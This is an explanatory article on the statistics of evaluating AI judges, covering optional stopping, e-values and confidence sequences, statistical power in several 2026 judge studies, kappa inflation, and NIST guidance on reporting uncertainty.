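Choosing when to stop is also a form of selection. If a team checks its results every day and stops as soon as they are significant, each check adds another chance of a false positive. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two forecasters who were equally good on average. When they tested for a difference at the 5% level after 150, 300, 450 and 600 questions, they found one forecaster significantly better 12% of the time. With more checks, the rate reached 15%. Larger tests don't lower this rate, because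 it depends on how many times the team checks.

The problem can arise unintentionally. Henzi and Ziegel note that people often try a method on a small part of the data first and continue only if the results are promising. ForecastBench's leaderboard updates every night, and Dominus gives 29 June 2026 as the date an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions. Anyone who checks two close scores every night and reports the first time the challenger leads will tend to do so when the challenger has been lucky.

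### Tests that allow constant checking

Henzi and Ziegel solve this with e-values, which work like a series of bets. Suppose an old judge gives each answer a 60% chance of being good and a new one gives it 80%. By the Brier score, the new judge is better only if the true chance is above the midpoint, 70%. The team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that the true chance is 75%. Each good answer multiplies this money by 0.75/0.70, or 1.071, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.25/0.30, or 0.833.

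If the true chance is 70%, the expected multiplier is 0.7 × 1.071 + 0.3 × 0.833 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the chance is lower, the team loses money on average. If the new judge is no better than the old one, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20. This lets the team check after every answer and declare the new judge better as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

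This approach has lower power. If 80% of the answers are good, the money reaches 20 within about 150 answers half the time, and within about 210 answers 80% of the time. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs about 100 answers for 80% power. The difference also shows up in the researchers' data on rain forecasts for Brussels airport five days ahead. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.0002 for the better of two methods, but the e-value was 17, just short of 20.

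These e-values test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Choe and Ramdas (2021) object in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that this is rarely the question of interest. A forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days would eventually disprove the claim that the other is always at least as good. Something like this may have happened in the rain forecasts for Zurich three days ahead, where two methods had the same average Brier score to three decimal places but the e-value was 32.

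Choe and Ramdas instead test which forecaster is better on average. Their main tool is a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that they recalculate after each item. There is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference over the items so far. The method works for any bounded score, such as the Brier score, and makes no assumptions about how the events arise. They applied it to 25,165 baseball games and needed roughly 10,000 of them to conclude that Las Vegas betting odds were better than the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight.

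A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval. If the variance of the score differences is known, a sequence from one of Choe and Ramdas's formulas extends at least 3.04 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Getting the same width takes about 2.4 times as many items, or about 2,060 instead of 860. A team may still use fewer items overall, because it can stop early if the difference is large. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) provides e-values for testing calibration in the same way.

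Teams that can plan their checks in advance can use a rule that needs fewer items, which the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977. For four equally spaced checks, it lowers the threshold at each one from 5% to about 1.8%, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The largest number of items the team might need rises by only about 20%, from 860 to about 1,030.

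## What can published tests of AI judges support at their present size?

Published tests of AI judges are usually large enough to detect large effects. They are less reliable for ranking judges that score within a few points of each other or for breaking results down by category. Four evaluations from 2026 report their counts in enough detail to check.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 as judges, with two other models for reference. The judges picked the better answer in pairs drawn from Chatbot Arena and two established test sets for AI judges, LLMBar and PandaLM. They also graded 200 technical answers on a three-level scale.

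*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested how 16 models respond to requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as inventing missing data. GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply was a refusal, and three people labelled 997 of the replies to check its judgments.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studies systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one entry may be the film "The Fast and the Furious" and the other the whole film series. Three AI judges scored each decision from 0 to 10.

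Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, ranked 39 models on tasks from the German public sector, partly using GPT-4o mini as a judge.

The table covers the first two evaluations. The last column assumes that exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of items.

| Test set | Items | Reported accuracy | 95% interval | Difference between two judges detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
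| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 74.2% | 72.2% to 76.1% | 2.0 points |
| SciIntBench | 997 | 90.8% | 88.8% to 92.4% | 2.8 points |
| PandaLM | 894 | 85.7% | 83.3% to 87.8% | 3.0 points |
| LLMBar | 419 | 90.0% | 86.8% to 92.5% | 4.3 points |
| Technical answers | 200 | 68.0% | 61.2% to 74.1% | 6.3 points |

The SciIntBench row is for GPT-5.5. The other rows give the best judge's score on each set, so luck has probably raised those scores a little.

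### Claims that stand easily

Ravideshik and Kejriwal switched the decision shown to the judge between "match" and "non-match" and left everything else the same. They counted how often the judge's score moved by more than 2 points. With 100 pairs per condition, the share ranged from 53% for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset to 99% for Claude Opus 4.7 on another. That gap is about nine standard errors, and roughly ten pairs per condition would have been enough to detect it.

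In the same study, stronger judges also reacted more often. A single comparison is weak evidence for this, since GPT-4o led GPT-4o-mini by only 7 points in two of the five combinations of dataset and alignment system. But the order was the same in all five, and the averages were 58% for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 93% for Claude, differences large enough that they are very unlikely to be luck.

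On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 61.7% for the next size up. That gain would be about 4.5 standard errors even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. LLMBar is also large enough to support Yang and colleagues' claim that good judges still have position bias. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts there when the two answers swapped places, with an interval of about 12% to 18%.

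SciIntBench's main result holds even under pessimistic assumptions about its judge. Models refused 79.4% of the most openly improper requests (Most Overt) but only 28.3% of the best disguised ones (Most Covert). The judge disagreed with the human majority on 12.5% of Most Overt requests and 3.5% of Most Covert ones. If all those disagreements had widened the gap, the true refusal rates would be about 67% and 32%, still 35 points apart.

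### Differences the tests were too small to find

None of the nine comparisons between one MiniMax release and the next was significant, and no difference was larger than 2.2 points. But if two releases disagreed on 10% of items, a test on LLMBar would have missed a 2-point improvement about three quarters of the time. Correcting for all 18 comparisons in the study raises the detectable difference on LLMBar from 4.3 points to about 5.9. Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that new releases bring no meaningful gains.

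In SciIntBench, GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of replies, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, matched it on 91.5%. The two judges gave the same verdict on 96.3% of all replies. At that rate of agreement, the human-labelled sample is large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.7 points, so Claude's 0.7-point lead is too small to rank them.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal emphasize that more than 50% of pairs had a large score change in every condition. That is true of their samples, but they also note that the interval extends below 50% in three of the 15 conditions. Showing that a true rate of 53% is above 50% would take about 1,700 pairs rather than 100.

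MÖVE's test of self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own model's answers, has a similar problem. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant sign of it in three judges and concluded that people choosing a judge need not worry about it. But the test had only 40 outputs from each judge's own model for each measure. If the scores, which run from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25, the test would often have missed a bias of less than about 0.12. Question-answering scores across the 39 models spanned only 0.21, so a bias too small to detect could still move a model many places in the ranking.

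### What is left after a breakdown by category

SciIntBench has five kinds of request. Four are for help with misconduct, disguised to different degrees, and the fifth is harmless. The researchers took 200 replies to each kind for human labelling, and three of the 1,000 were unusable.

| Kind of request | Labelled replies | Judge agrees with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 200 | 87.5% | 82% to 91% |
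| Overt | 200 | 93.0% | 89% to 96% |
| Covert | 197 | 77.7% | 71% to 83% |
| Most Covert | 200 | 96.5% | 93% to 98% |
| Benign | 200 | 99.0% | 96% to 100% |

GPT-5.5 was clearly less reliable on Covert requests than on Overt, Most Covert or Benign ones. The gap between Covert and Most Overt is less certain. It is 2.6 standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only comparison, but the threshold when comparing all ten pairs of categories is 2.81.

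The low agreement on Covert requests also weakens one of the benchmark's results. The judge labeled 45.4% of responses to these requests as refusals, between the rates for Most Covert (28.3%) and Overt (55.5%). If all the judge's disagreements with people went in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 23% or as high as 68%. Errors are rarely that one-sided, but the order of the middle categories depends on their direction. A correction based on the 197 human labels, such as prediction-powered inference, would narrow this range.

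Finer breakdowns soon run out of labels. The researchers balanced the sample across ten areas of research ethics, such as plagiarism and peer review, and across the 16 models. If the judge is right about 91% of the time overall, these are the differences in its accuracy that the sample could detect:

| Breakdown | Labelled replies per group | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| By kind of request | 200 | 8 points |
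| By area of research ethics | 100 | 11 points |
| By model | 62 | 15 points |
| By area and kind of request | 20 | 26 points |

Meguimtsop and colleagues report that models refuse more often in some areas than in others. Their comparison uses thousands of judged replies, but it depends on the judge being about equally accurate in every area, and 100 labels per area are too few to confirm that. Detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two areas would take about 525 labelled replies in each, or about 5,250 for all ten areas.

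### Problems that more items would not fix

SciIntBench reports 90.8% agreement between GPT-5.5 and the human majority, with a kappa of 0.857, which by convention is "almost perfect" agreement. With only two possible verdicts, 90.8% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.82. The reported kappa is higher because it apparently covers four labels: compliance and refusal for improper requests, and helpful compliance and false refusal for harmless ones.

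The judge had different instructions for the two kinds of request, so it could never confuse one pair of labels with the other. Treating the two pairs as four labels lowers the agreement expected by chance from about 50% to 36%, which raises kappa. On the improper requests alone, agreement was 88.7% and kappa was about 0.77, which is still good. A larger sample would have made the inflated four-label kappa more precise without correcting it.

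The entity-alignment study may have a more serious problem. Its main claim is that judges are bad at separating right decisions from wrong ones when they can see the decision, based on an AUC as low as 0.12 in some conditions. Each condition had 500 pairs, half of them matches according to the alignment system, so the standard error is below 0.03 and luck can't explain the result.

But the published figures suggest that this AUC doesn't measure what it should. On one dataset, the alignment system's first choice is right about 97% of the time. The non-matches were random pairs of entries, which almost never refer to the same thing, so about 99% of all decisions should have been correct. GPT-4o accepted nearly all of them, yet the reported accuracy of the accepted decisions is only 50.1%.

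Matches make up half the sample, so the AUC calculation seems to have counted matches, rather than correct decisions, as the positive cases. If so, GPT-4o's AUC of 0.123 would mean only that it was more confident about the non-matches, which would be reasonable because two random entries are easy to tell apart.

### Tiers instead of ranks

MÖVE gives each of its 39 models a confidence interval. In question answering, the top model's interval overlaps with those of 15 others, and the intervals overlap in 36 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. In topic extraction, seven models share the top tier. In summarization, Mistral-Large-3 ranks first, and its interval overlaps with no other model's.

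Dalerci and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the question-answering and topic-extraction ranks as broad tiers. Their overlap rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test, and a paired comparison on shared items would probably separate some of the 16 models. But the intervals leave out some sources of uncertainty, such as prompt wording. When the researchers tried three wordings of the summarization prompt on 15 models, some moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking.

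They also checked how well three AI judges agreed with one another, using 200 outputs for each measure. Only factual correctness in question answering reached the conventional minimum of 0.67 for acceptable reliability, scoring 0.679. With 200 items, a correlation of 0.68 between two judges has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.75, so that pass is uncertain, although the worst measure, at 0.42, clearly failed.

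### How many papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results. Arawjo states this finding more broadly, writing that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

The review covers papers from six leading conferences that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the figure doesn't show what researchers do now. It also isn't specific to tests of AI judges, although 17.1% of the benchmarks used an AI judge for at least some of their scoring.

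The checks on the review's screening and coding used small samples. GPT-4o mini did the first screening, cutting 2,189 articles to 522, and the researchers checked its choices on 50 articles. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the final articles, and their agreement across all the questions averaged 0.524 on a scale like kappa. The 16% figure is therefore uncertain, but coding errors are unlikely to hide a majority of papers that report uncertainty.

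Error bars also depend on how researchers choose the items. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, which the usual formulas assume. For the rest, the error bars apply to other items chosen the same way, which may differ from the cases the judge will be used on.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated tests of language models in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says one of its three parts covers how to analyze and report results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not claiming more than a benchmark was designed to show. The comment period closed in March, and no final version appears to be public as of early December.

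A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy), and asks evaluators to say which they mean. For example, GLM-5.1 graded 68% of Yang and colleagues' 200 technical answers correctly. That figure has little uncertainty as a measure of accuracy on those 200 answers, because the judge ran at a low temperature and would probably give mostly the same verdicts again. It is much less certain as an estimate of accuracy on similar answers, with an interval from 61% to 74%.

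The report also recommends a kind of statistical model that, like item response theory, estimates how difficult each question is. On results from 22 language models, this model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average did, but it relies on more assumptions.

The most direct advice on AI judges comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias and calibration. It mentions power analysis as a way to assess the number of test items, but doesn't say how large the human-labelled sample should be or cover how to interpret results. SciIntBench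 follows this advice with a balanced sample of 1,000 replies, which is large enough to validate the judge overall but too small to validate it in each area of research ethics.

### What to look for in a report

A reader can check most claims about an AI judge with a few facts:

- The number of items in each part of the test. One of MÖVE's summarization datasets has 40 items but counts as much as public ones with more than 800. If scores vary equally in both, the small set adds about 20 times as much variance to the average. Weighting datasets by size would shrink the top tier in question answering from 16 models to 4, but would also reduce the influence of the data written for German public administration.
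- How often exactly one of two judges was right. On the technical answers, the largest Qwen3 model scored 53.0% and the smallest 59.5%. That drop is significant only if exactly one of them was right on fewer than about 22% of the answers.
- The number of judges, if the claim is about judges in general. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and position bias, but it comes from eight judges. Even if all eight were independent, the interval would run from about −0.99 to −0.77, and they belong to only two model families.
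- How many verdicts were unusable. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no valid verdict on 24 of the 997 human-labelled replies in SciIntBench. If those count as errors, its agreement falls from 91.5% to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's.
- How often people agreed with each other. All three annotators gave the same label to 98% of the replies to harmless requests in SciIntBench but only 77.2% of the replies to Covert ones, so part of the judge's poor result there comes from cases on which people also disagree.
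- What a good judge would score. In the entity-alignment study, the judges had to say whether the decision they saw was correct, so a good judge should change its score when the decision is reversed. Claude's 99% may therefore be a sign of skill, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal caution against reading it as proof of bias.
- Which kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. When GPT-4o mini scored the same MÖVE outputs ten times for faithfulness to the source text, the 95% interval for its average was only 0.014 wide. Replacing it with Mistral-Large-3 raised the average by 0.075, about five times as much.
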